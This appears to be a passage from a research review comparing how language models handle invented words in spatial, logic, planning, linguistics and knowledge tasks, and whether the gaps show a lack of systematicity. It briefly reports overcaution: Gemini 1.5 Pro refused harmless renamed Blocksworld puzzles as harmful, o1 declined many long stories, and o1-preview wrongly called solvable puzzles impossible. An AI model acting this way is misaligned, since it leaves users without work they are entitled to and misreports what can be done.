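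The person at the front of the line is in front of everyone else, so the one sentence that mentions them is enough to answer the question, however long the line is. These scores therefore don't measure the effect of adding hops. A model that understood the direction word could skip the rest of the chain, whereas a DecompSR solver has to add up every step. Near-chance accuracy on this task suggests that models have trouble with the words themselves.

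Jiang and Zhai also found that reasoning improves accuracy on long inputs in ordinary English. Across lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the original puzzles correctly with reasoning switched off and 99.9% with high reasoning effort.

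## Invented words and longer problems in logic, planning and linguistics

Invented words can also lower models' accuracy outside spatial reasoning, but the effect varies widely. In one planning test, renaming the moves lowered one model's accuracy by four-fifths. In a test about people and places, several models did slightly better with invented names than with real ones. The studies differ in which words the researchers replaced, how a model could learn what the new words meant, and how much it could write before answering.

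### Cats and wumpuses

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, tested deduction with chains of statements about categories. For example, if every cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, and Fae is a cat, then Fae is not herbivorous. Each hop puts Fae in one more category or gives Fae one more property. Their program-generated dataset, PrOntoQA, contains true-or-false questions with chains of one, three or five hops. Every prompt included eight solved questions with their working.

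The questions come in three versions. The true version uses real categories and facts. The false version uses real words but links them at random, so a question may include the statement that all mammals are cats. The fictional version uses invented words, as in "Every vumpus is a numpus". The prompt doesn't define the invented words, and the solver doesn't need definitions, because the answer depends only on which categories contain which. In DecompSR, by contrast, a solver has to learn that "voure" means right before it can name the direction in English.

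In September 2022, Saparov and He gave 400 questions per condition to several versions of GPT-3. Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. It did well on questions with one and three hops. At five hops, its performance depended on the order of the statements. When they ran opposite to the order of the proof, it gave a valid proof for only 54.5% of the fictional questions, which used invented words. On questions whose statements were true in the real world, its accuracy did not fall between three hops and five.

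The gap between true and fictional questions widened as the chains grew. The true version was easier because the model already knew many of the conclusions and could skip the hops in between. The invented words did not cause the gap, since the model did slightly worse on the false version, which used ordinary words, than on the fictional one. Prior knowledge can't produce such a gap in DecompSR, because its English stories describe random arrangements of made-up objects.

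Most failures began with a step that was valid but unhelpful. In one question, Alex is a zumpus and the model has to decide whether Alex is hot. It correctly derived "Alex is a dumpus" and should then have used "Every dumpus is not hot". Instead it used "Dumpuses are vumpuses", missed the answer, made up a rule, and ended with "True". Sampling 40 answers and choosing the best-supported one raised accuracy only to 56%, and showing the model examples of backtracking raised it to 55%. Longer chains give the model more chances to take an unhelpful step, whatever the vocabulary. A default DecompSR story has no side branches, so it largely avoids this source of error.

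Text-davinci-002 is long obsolete, and more recent work on logic suggests that the form of the new words matters and that arbitrary labels are not always a handicap. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), ChatGPT reasoned better when relations had labels such as "r1" than when they had strings of four to eight random letters, such as "yufevh". The paper attributes this to the tokeniser, which breaks such strings into single letters. Meaningless strings that fit in one token did not help, because the model often treated them as typing errors.

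Performance can also drop sharply without invented words. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) restated logic questions in roundabout but equivalent forms, for example by replacing the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with planet names. Average performance on the four tasks fell by 41% to 49% in a test that included GPT-4o and the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nonce words may lower performance partly because they add a step of interpretation.

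### Renaming the moves in a planning puzzle

In Blocksworld, a solver must rearrange blocks on a table into a given set of stacks, moving one block at a time. A file lists the possible actions, the conditions each one requires, and what it changes. For instance, a block can be placed on another only if the lower block has nothing on it already. The answer is a plan, a list of actions that leads from the starting arrangement to the goal.

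*PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, includes versions that replace the names of the actions, facts and objects with misleading words (known as Mystery Blocksworld) or random strings. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules.

The file still defines the new names by giving the conditions and effects of every action, but it does so using other renamed words. A solver can follow these rules without knowing that they are about blocks, much as it can reason about wumpuses. If it works out what the names stand for, it can also use what it knows about stacking.

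Length is the number of actions in the shortest plan. This differs slightly from a hop count because the solver has to find the actions as well as apply them, whereas a DecompSR solver only has to put given steps in order and add them.

Models of the GPT-3 era almost always failed on the renamed puzzles. When asked for the shortest plan in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), no model solved more than 8 of 600 puzzles with misleading names or more than 4 of 600 with random ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary language models with OpenAI's first reasoning models on 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. The table gives results for prompts without a solved example.

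| Model | Ordinary names (%) | Misleading names (%) | Random strings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 | 3.5 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |

The last column is not strictly comparable with the others, because Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the prompt format for the random strings. The misleading names caused Gemini 1.5 Pro to refuse the puzzles on the grounds that an answer would be harmful.

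These puzzles need between 2 and 16 actions. On 110 larger puzzles needing 20 to 40 actions, o1-preview solved only 23.6% even with the ordinary names, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. Its accuracy on the renamed puzzles also fell quickly with length. It spent longer on them, averaging 83 seconds with misleading names and 111 with random strings, compared with 40 with ordinary names. It wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable random-string puzzles impossible, but none of the ordinary ones. The related model o1 similarly declined to answer many of the longer DecompSR stories.

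*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. It took 40 Blocksworld puzzles, none needing more than ten actions, and replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless ones, while the puzzles and their shortest plans stayed the same. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 of the 40 with the original names, 25 with a quarter of them replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three-quarters and 16 with all. The model always attempted a plan, and the extra failures came from malformed or illegal actions.

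With only 40 puzzles, the difference between 15 and 16 is too small to matter, but the fall from 27 to 16 is probably real. It shows that changing only the names can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on short problems. But Qwen 2.5-72B is not a reasoning model, and Debnath and colleagues limited its output to 2,048 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

### Frontier models on renamed planning puzzles

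Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They wrote 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight planning domains, including elevators and planetary rovers. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. Each prompt contained the full rules and two solved examples from other domains, and a program checked every plan. In a second version of each task, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

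Corrêa and colleagues do not give accuracy by plan length, but their results by domain allow a rough comparison. The longest plan that a standard planning program found had 252 actions or fewer in four domains (Spanner, Floortile, Transport and Childsnack) and 860 or more in the other four (Sokoban, Rovers, Blocksworld and Miconic). For each group, the last two columns of the table give the number of tasks solved with random strings as a percentage of the number solved with ordinary names.

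| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Kept, shorter-plan domains (%) | Kept, longer-plan domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 77 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 99 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 79 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 82 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94 | 94 |

The gap is much smaller for the newest models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks when the names changed, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. With random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as the best conventional planner, which solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

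DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a larger share of their solved tasks in the longer-plan domains. The difference for GPT-5 is borderline, and the two Gemini 3 models show no such loss. This is weak evidence about length, because the domains differ in many other ways and the models may have solved mainly the smaller tasks in each. Each model attempted each task only once, so chance accounts for some of the differences. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random strings than with ordinary names.

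Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the domains from their rules alone, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. It could then draw on anything it had learned about them in training. But recognition does not explain its success, because it lost a net seven tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven in the four it never did. It also wrote much more when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Similarly, o4-mini wrote more about nonce stories than about English ones.

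Some models do badly on renamed puzzles even when they have room to write out their working. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 92% of 300 Blocksworld puzzles with ordinary names and 18% after renaming. It wrote out its working both times, averaging 556 tokens on the original puzzles and 3,837 on the renamed ones. The reasoning model QwQ-32B did well on both versions, and its successful solutions to the renamed puzzles were typically 15,000 or 20,000 tokens long. Reasoning models' training may teach them to use the extra space, for instance to check a guess about what a name means and revise it.

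### Translating the names back

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) proposed a way to separate a model's ability to read the names from its ability to plan. If a model can combine steps of reasoning, the performance gap between renamed and ordinary Blocksworld should shrink substantially once the prompt explains how to translate the names back.

A test from November 2026 comes close to this, using o4-mini, the reasoning model that got half of DecompSR's one-hop nonce stories wrong. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* describes a method for choosing names that make planning hard for a model. In one renamed domain, o4-mini produced valid plans 60% of the time, which rose to 98% when the researchers asked it to translate the names first. They gave it no dictionary, so it must have worked out the meanings from the rules.

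So o4-mini could plan in the renamed domain but often failed to translate the names unless prompted. The same may be true of the nonce stories, where the model isn't instructed to write out a dictionary first. The remedy was less effective in Blocksworld, though o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 could still recover most of the meanings. Names that researchers chose to be difficult also caused steep losses in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-Next-80B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, particularly in Blocksworld, although random strings barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro.

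### Linguistics puzzles in altered spelling

The UK Linguistics Olympiad sets puzzles about languages that contestants are unlikely to know. A typical puzzle gives a few sentences with translations, and the contestant works out enough of the vocabulary and grammar to translate some more. For *LINGOLY-TOO* (2025), Khouja and colleagues respelled such puzzles by swapping letters according to rules that preserve the patterns a solver needs. The reasoning stays the same, but a model can no longer rely on having seen the language in training. The models they tested, including o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, did better on average with the original spelling.

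*LINGOLY-TOO* is the closest match to DecompSR's nonce stories in one respect, because the solver has to infer the meanings of words from paired sentences. But a solver who doesn't know the language must infer them in the original spelling too. The gap between the original and altered spellings therefore mainly measures how much a model gains from already knowing something about the language, along with any trouble it has reading strange strings. DecompSR's gap includes all the difficulty of learning the words, since its English version has no new words to learn. The linguistics puzzles also have no hop count, so they cannot show whether the gap changes as a chain grows.

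### Invented people and places

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, generated two matching collections of encyclopedia-style pages. One uses the real names of people, places and institutions, and the other replaces them with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Related names change together, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The rest of the language, including terms such as "born in" and "employer", stays in English, so a model never has to learn a new relation.

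They wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that require two to four hops, such as where the chairperson of a certain princess's family lives. They scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores of two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, in four settings.

| Setting | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | gpt-oss-120b, real names | gpt-oss-120b, invented names |
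|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| One search for documents | 49.8 | 24.4 | 43.5 | 22.1 |
| Repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 23.6 |
| All necessary documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | 73.6 | 82.8 |

Without documents, a model can answer only from memory, which is useless for an invented world. As the questions became more complex, scores for real names fell while those for invented names stayed at about zero, so the gap narrowed. This is the same floor effect that closes GPT-4o's gap on long DecompSR stories, so the narrowing is not evidence about reasoning.

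The last row is the fairest test of reasoning, because the prompt contains every fact the model needs, spread among ten documents, some of them irrelevant. Both models did better with invented names, as did Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names remind models of facts that interfere with the information in the documents. Similarly, invented object names barely hurt performance in DecompSR, but invented direction words hurt it a great deal, so models seem to handle new names for things much more easily than new words for relations.

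When the models had to search, the gap reappeared, largely because the search system found fewer of the relevant documents. A single search retrieved 56% of them for real names and 45% for invented ones. The gap also persisted when a model had to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. With the full text of each page, GPT-5-mini succeeded 52.3% of the time in the real world and 30.6% in the invented one. Someone who knows that Hinton worked in Toronto and that the actor Ryan Reynolds is Canadian can guess a route between their pages, but prior knowledge doesn't help with an invented person such as Caleb Ardent.

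Reasoning training hardly affected this advantage. The gap in the link-clicking task was 17.8 points for the ordinary version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 16.9 points for the reasoning version. Thinking longer can help a model make up for unfamiliar words, but it can't supply missing facts. Gu and colleagues measured a route's difficulty by the average number of clicks someone choosing links at random would need, and the gap was somewhat smaller on the easiest routes.

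### How the studies compare

The table sorts the tests by how a model can find out what the invented words mean. It includes the spatial and family-relation tests from earlier sections. "Length" means the number of hops, or the plan length in the planning tests.

| Study | What was replaced | Source of the meaning | Gap as length grows | Gap with newer or reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saparov and He | Categories | Not needed | Widens against true facts, but not clearly against false ones | Only GPT-3 models tested |
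| Gu and colleagues, documents supplied | Names of people and places | Documents | Absent or reversed at two to four hops | Absent or reversed in all four models |
| Cohn and Blackwell | Spatial and temporal relations | English definitions | Not tested beyond two relations | Small or absent for o1 |
| Pashby | Family relations | English definitions | Mixed | Closes with 512 tokens of reasoning |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Actions, facts and objects | Formal rules | Seems to widen for DeepSeek-R1, steady for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Shrinks from 41% to 6% of solved tasks |
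| Debnath and colleagues | Actions and facts | Formal rules | Length held fixed | No reasoning model tested |
| Jiang and Zhai | Direction words | Only their relation to each other | Not informative | Large with little or no reasoning |
| McPheat and colleagues | Direction words | Worked examples | About constant as a ratio for o4-mini, up to 20 hops | Smaller for o4-mini than for GPT-4o at one hop |
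| Khouja and colleagues | Spelling of foreign words | Worked examples | No hop count | Present in o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 |

Defining the new words seems to help a great deal. In the studies that do so, the gap is small or shrinking for models that can reason at length. It remains large where a model has to infer the meanings of new relations from examples, as o4-mini did in DecompSR. But the models and tasks also differ between studies, so the definitions may not be the cause.

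Jiang and Zhai's near-chance scores seem to conflict with this, but their prompt related each invented direction word only to its opposite, and the models were allowed little or no reasoning. Pashby's models also had a gap until they were allowed to reason. A definition probably helps only a model that is allowed enough reasoning to apply it, and GPT-4.1's failures on renamed Blocksworld show that some models cannot apply it even then.

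The studies also disagree about how length affects the gap between real and invented words, and three differences in design could explain why. In PrOntoQA, longer chains let the model skip more hops using facts it already knew, which gave true statements an advantage unrelated to vocabulary. In *SynthWorlds* without documents, scores for invented names were already at zero, so the gap could only shrink. In the planning tests, as in DecompSR, the loss from invented names may stay steady with length if a model works out the new names once, and grow if it has to reread them at every step.

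DeepSeek-R1's heavy losses in the domains with longer plans would fit repeated misreading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's even losses would fit a single translation, as would o4-mini's steady ratio on DecompSR. This explanation remains untested because none of these studies varies both the definitions and the problem length while keeping everything else the same.

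## Whether a gap shows that systematicity is missing

From the gap between English and nonce scores, McPheat and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o "cannot systematically understand and compose". They do not set out the reasoning step by step, but it seems to rest on four premises:

1. An English story and its nonce version pose the same problem.
2. The familiarisation prompt gives the model enough to know the nonce words.
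3. A systematic reasoner that knows the words scores the same on both versions.
4. GPT-4o and o4-mini score much lower on the nonce version.

The last premise is the easiest to accept. On short chains, both models do much worse in nonce words than in English, and chance cannot explain the difference, although floor effects make the comparison less clear on long chains. But the evidence covers only two OpenAI models, both now old, while DecompSR's abstract makes a claim about large language models in general. On the renamed planning puzzles, the newest models had nearly closed the gap. The gap is not limited to models that answer at once, though, since one of the two OpenAI models writes out its reasoning and still shows it.

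### Whether the two versions pose the same problem

The nonce stories differ from the English ones in phrasing as well as vocabulary, since they use only two plain sentence frames. Either difference could be responsible for a gap.

The plainer phrasing of the nonce stories should help the models, so it can't have caused the gap, though it may have hidden part of it. The hidden part is probably small, because both models answered 99% of the one-hop English stories correctly despite the roundabout phrasing. Writing the English stories in the same two frames as the nonce stories ("to the right of B" and "at B's right") would remove the doubt.

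The prompts also differ, which could have lowered accuracy on the nonce stories. The default prompt's solved examples have the same format as the test question, but in the familiarisation prompt each solved nonce story comes with an English version, which the test story lacks. Running the English stories with the familiarisation prompt would show how much the format alone lowers accuracy.

The format of a test can greatly affect a model's score. Vegner and colleagues describe a test called COGS, in which a network turns English sentences into logical formulas. Other researchers later rewrote the formulas without changing their meanings, for example by removing symbols that carried no information, and the same networks did much better on sentence structures they had not seen in training. Taken as a measure of systematicity, the original scores were too low.

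A more basic objection to the first premise is that it depends on the second, because the two versions are the same problem only for a solver that already knows the words.

### Whether the model knew the words

A careful solver could work out all eight words from the familiarisation prompt, despite its three mismatched pairs. But the argument holds only if GPT-4o and o4-mini did work them out, because only a solver that knows the words should do equally well on both versions. Their one-hop nonce scores of 37% and 51% show that they often did not.

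A defender of the argument could reply that the test is meant to reveal exactly this failure. A mind that can't learn eight words from 25 translated sentences is inflexible, and flexibility with new material is part of what people admire in human thought. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, also make this connection, with the example of a child who learns to "skip" and can then understand "skip backwards" or "skip around a cone twice".

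The defender is right that the models failed at something people do well. But the child in the example has already learned the word, and systematicity concerns how the child then uses it. Fodor and Pylyshyn also treated vocabulary as separate from systematicity. The one-hop scores support the narrower conclusion that these two models are bad at learning word meanings from this prompt.

Language models can sometimes infer a code from examples. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) gave people and models puzzles in which each word has a string of symbols. In one, "horse" has four asterisks, "ant" has six exclamation marks and "chicken" has two, and the task is to give the string for "human". The number of symbols is the number of legs, and the asterisk marks a mammal, so the answer is two asterisks. The best model did as well as people on all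 the puzzles of this kind, and better on those that combine several properties, where people did worst.

In a related set of puzzles, an irrelevant line or a change in the order of the examples disrupted models more than people. McPheat and colleagues showed every model the same five examples in the same order. Testing other orders would show whether the nonce scores depend on the order used.

### People and invented words

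The idea of systematicity came from reflection on human thought, so a gap that people also show can't prove that systematicity is missing. McPheat and colleagues did not test people on their stories, so the best available evidence about people comes from other tasks.

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for online piecework, and kept the 25 who passed attention checks. The participants learned seven invented words from 14 examples, each pairing a phrase with a row of coloured circles. Four of the words stood for colours. The other three were instructions to repeat a colour, alternate two colours, or reverse the order of whatever stood on either side.

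The participants then translated ten new phrases. They gave exactly the right circles in 80.7% of cases, and in 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Someone who guessed the colours of a two-circle answer at random would be right 2.8% of the time.

People can learn invented words from a handful of examples and combine them straight away, though the participants had help. They studied the instruction words one at a time, with feedback on their attempts to reproduce the examples, before combining the words. They spent 23 minutes on the experiment on average, and the examples stayed on the screen throughout, as they stay in a model's prompt.

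Lake and Baroni also discarded a participant's answers for any stage in which the participant could not reproduce all the examples within three attempts, which removed 13% of the remaining data. The 80.7% score therefore comes from people who had shown that they knew the words. McPheat and colleagues did not filter answers this way. To make o4-mini's nonce scores comparable, they would have to count only the stories whose direction words o4-mini could translate when asked.

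The participants' mistakes suggest that DecompSR might be awkward for people too. In a second experiment, Lake and Baroni showed 29 other people seven invented phrases without examples and asked them to guess which circles each phrase stood for. All but two gave a different answer for every phrase, as if different words must have different meanings. DecompSR has two words for each direction, so a person with this habit would resist accepting that "voure" and "writent" both mean right. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test.

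Lake and Baroni had no version of their task in ordinary words, so their experiment can't show how large a gap people have. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues, 2025) measures people's gap directly in Turkish and Finnish, which build long words by adding endings to a root in a fixed order. The solver receives a root and a jumbled list of endings and has to assemble the word. The root is either real, such as "kişi" (person), or invented, such as "nisi". When it is invented, the prompt gives the real root as its meaning.

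Native speakers did about 3 points worse with invented roots in Turkish and 1.7 points worse in Finnish. GPT-4, the best of the models tested, did about 10 points worse. But it was already 43 points behind the Turkish speakers on real roots, so most of its trouble did not come from invented words. As the number of endings grew, up to seven in Turkish, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero, while people's did not consistently fall.

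In another task, the solver judged whether different arrangements of the same root and endings were correct words. A solver got credit only for judging every arrangement correctly, so lucky guesses had little effect on scores. GPT-4 was 19.1 points behind the Turkish speakers on real roots and 46.5 points behind on invented ones, while the speakers' own scores fell only about 2 points from real roots to invented ones.

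This comes closer than DecompSR to testing whether abilities come in connected sets, and people did better on it. But the human sample had only two volunteers per language. Each Turkish speaker saw 70 words of each kind, so a 3-point gap is about two words.

### When people do worse on the same problem

The gap in people's performance can be much larger when the reasoning is hard. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and models logic problems with the same form but different content. The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with the conclusion that follows. People did well whether the comparison was true, false or about nonsense things.

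They did worse on arguments with two premises and a conclusion, where they tended to accept whatever sounded true. In an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

The largest difficulties came in a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. Many more people succeed when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

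When Lampinen and colleagues ran their own versions, people overall did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. In another study they cite, even academic mathematicians got the arbitrary puzzle right less than half the time. Language models generally did better than people, and strong models did better on arbitrary and nonsense rules when they wrote out their working.

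A person may solve the drinking puzzle but not the one with letters and numbers, although both have the same logic. If a systematic reasoner must score the same on both, then neither this person nor most mathematicians reason systematically, a conclusion few people who use the concept would accept.

Gaps in people's performance are usually excused by distinguishing competence (what a mind is able to do) from performance (what it does on a given occasion). Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of someone whose grasp of language is intact but who stumbles over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" because of an unpleasant experience with a man called Bill. If distraction or difficulty can excuse a gap in people, something similar might excuse one in a model, and GPT-4o had the handicap of answering without any written working.

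These problems are only partly comparable to DecompSR. People's beliefs help them with some versions of the problems and mislead them on others, whereas readers have no prior beliefs about the content of an English DecompSR story. The comparison task also used nonsense words only for the things being compared and kept the word "bigger", so its nonsense words are more like DecompSR's invented object names, which GPT-4o and o4-mini handled well.

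The evidence from people supports a weaker premise than the one the argument uses. A systematic reasoner that knows what the words mean should lose only a little accuracy when the words are new, at least on easy problems. The models' gaps of 48 and 62 points at one hop are far larger than the 3 points that Turkish speakers lost. But the Turkish speakers were given the meaning of each invented root, while the models had to work out what their new words meant, so the size of the gap doesn't show which ability the models lack.

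### Whether trained networks meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Researchers also disagree about whether neural networks can be systematic at all. Lake and Baroni hold that they can if their training gives them practice at it. They call their method meta-learning for compositionality, where meta-learning means learning how to learn. They trained a small network on 100,000 puzzles like the one they gave to people. Each puzzle had its own random vocabulary and rules, so the network had to work out what the words meant from the examples rather than memorise them.

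The network was a transformer, the design that large language models are also based on, but it had only about 1.4 million parameters. The most systematic network from ten training runs got every test phrase right when it gave its top answer. When Lake and Baroni sampled from its possible answers, as a chatbot does, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the 80.7% for people. On longer answers it scored 77.8%, against 72.5% for people. The resemblance is partly built in, because Lake and Baroni added human-like mistakes to the training data at about the rate people made them.

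The method also worked on SCAN, the test in which networks turn commands into actions. An ordinary network that had seen "jump" only by itself in training got 99.27% of the commands wrong. A network that had practiced with changing word meanings got 0.22% wrong, but it failed on every command that required longer sequences than those in training. Lake and Baroni count this as a failure of productivity, which they consider largely separate from systematicity.

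Goodale and Mascarenhas reject the claim that this network behaves systematically. They tested it on 100 phrases under every possible assignment of colours to words. It got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none. One phrase it often got wrong differed by a single colour word from a phrase it always got right. The network gave the intended answer to the harder phrase under 46% of the assignments, ranging from 16% to 62% depending on which colour had appeared only in isolation.

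It also could not learn a rule that repeats a colour once or nine times, because its training puzzles contained only rules with outputs of two to eight circles. A new network trained without rules of length four could not reliably learn one.

Woydt and colleagues found other weaknesses. Of Lake and Baroni's 200 held-out puzzles, 179 used a combination of rules that also occurred in training, differing only in which word stood for what. Success on them might therefore depend partly on memory. On its worst puzzle, the network was right only 41% of the time because it confused a word for "twice" with one for "three times". The only example containing the word for "twice" also contained the other word. DecompSR's "imach" poses a similar problem for a model because the word appears only inside diagonals.

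These are serious failures, but nobody tested people on the new phrases, and DecompSR's nonce scores have the same shortcoming. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit this, and say they strongly suspect that people would do better. They are probably right about the missing rule of length four, since it is hard to imagine a person who can repeat a colour three or five times but not four.

Goodale and Mascarenhas's more important objection is that the challenge was always about more than behaviour. A symbolic system could lack one of two related abilities only if someone added a special rule to block it, whereas nothing in a network's design prevents such gaps. They complain that Lake and Baroni never explain why their training would guarantee that a network with one ability also has the other.

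Lake and Baroni attribute the network's systematicity to practice rather than design. They suggest that the same may be partly true of children, whose ability to combine ideas seems to change between infancy and preschool. The disagreement is about where human systematicity comes from. If every mind has it by nature, an explanation that depends on the right training doesn't show why no one lacks it, but if people acquire it through practice, training is a reasonable place to look. Lake and Baroni concede that children do not practise on thousands of artificial grammars.

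### Practice and systematicity in other tasks

Other experiments support the view that practice matters. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network that had practised on many related tasks could combine rules it had inferred from a few examples, even for pairings of colours and animals that the examples left out. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped than when they were mixed. DecompSR's five stories mix all eight nonce words, so grouping the examples by direction might help a model learn the words.

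*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to pictures instead of words. Its puzzles show a coloured object on a ten-by-ten grid before and after a change. The object's shape determines one change, such as a rotation, its colour another, and the presence of a second object a third. A solver sees twelve examples in which one or two of these changes apply, and must then predict the result when all three apply. An easier comparison task shows three examples of the full combination.

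| Model | Examples show the full combination (%) | Examples show only one or two changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| Language model specialised for grid puzzles | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| The same model, trained further on the examples | Not tested | 78.2 |
| Small network with practice at combining | 99.9 | 78.3 |

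This is a better test of recombination than DecompSR's nonce stories, because the examples show every part and only the combination is new. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did badly on the easier task, so they may have had trouble with the grids themselves. The result for o3-mini is more informative, because the model could often copy a combination it had seen but almost never built one from its parts. In over 30% of its errors, it applied only one of the three changes.

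The specialised language model's score rose from 0.7% to 78.2% after a little further training on the examples included in the test puzzles, none of which showed the full combination. A low score measures what a model can do with its training so far, and is weak evidence about what its design can learn.

The small network also relied on examples that combine two changes. Mondorf and colleagues trained four versions of it on different divisions of the data, and accuracy averaged 86.7%. When they removed those examples, so that the network had to combine three single changes, the average fell to 21.0%. The network was much more reliable at extending a combination by one step than at building one from single changes.

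### What evidence from inside a model would add

A model might fail on a nonce story for several reasons, and its accuracy doesn't show which. It may never have connected "voure" with "right". It may have made the connection but not used it when adding up the steps. Or it may treat "voure" as "right" in some sentences but not in others, which would be unsystematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

Researchers could tell these cases apart in a small model whose weights are public, such as Qwen3-8B. McPheat and colleagues have already run it on the English stories, where it scored 81% at one hop and 40% at two. Researchers could compare the model's internal state when it reads "voure" with its state when it reads "right". If the two were similar, that would suggest the model had learned the word.

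A resemblance would not show that the model uses what it has learned. To test that, researchers would have to intervene, for example by replacing the state for "voure" with the state for "unclust", which means left. A model that relied on the state for "voure" should then place the object on the other side. If this worked wherever the word occurred and for any number of hops, the model would have a single reusable element for "voure", which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by a systematic representation.

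Some earlier findings suggest that such elements exist. Vegner and colleagues cite Feng and Steinhardt, who found internal patterns that large models use to keep track of which things belong together in a sentence. Other researchers have extracted components that perform a particular operation and made them work in new contexts. However, the subject and object could not trade places in Feng and Steinhardt's sentences, so the experiment did not test whether the model could handle both orders. DecompSR would allow that test, because "A is at B's voure" and "B is at A's voure" are both sensible.

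Even a clear result would leave part of the dispute open. As Woydt and colleagues note, Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that someone could build a network with compositional abilities. Finding a reusable element for "voure" in Qwen3-8B would not explain why every network trained the same way should have one, which is the explanation Goodale and Mascarenhas ask for.
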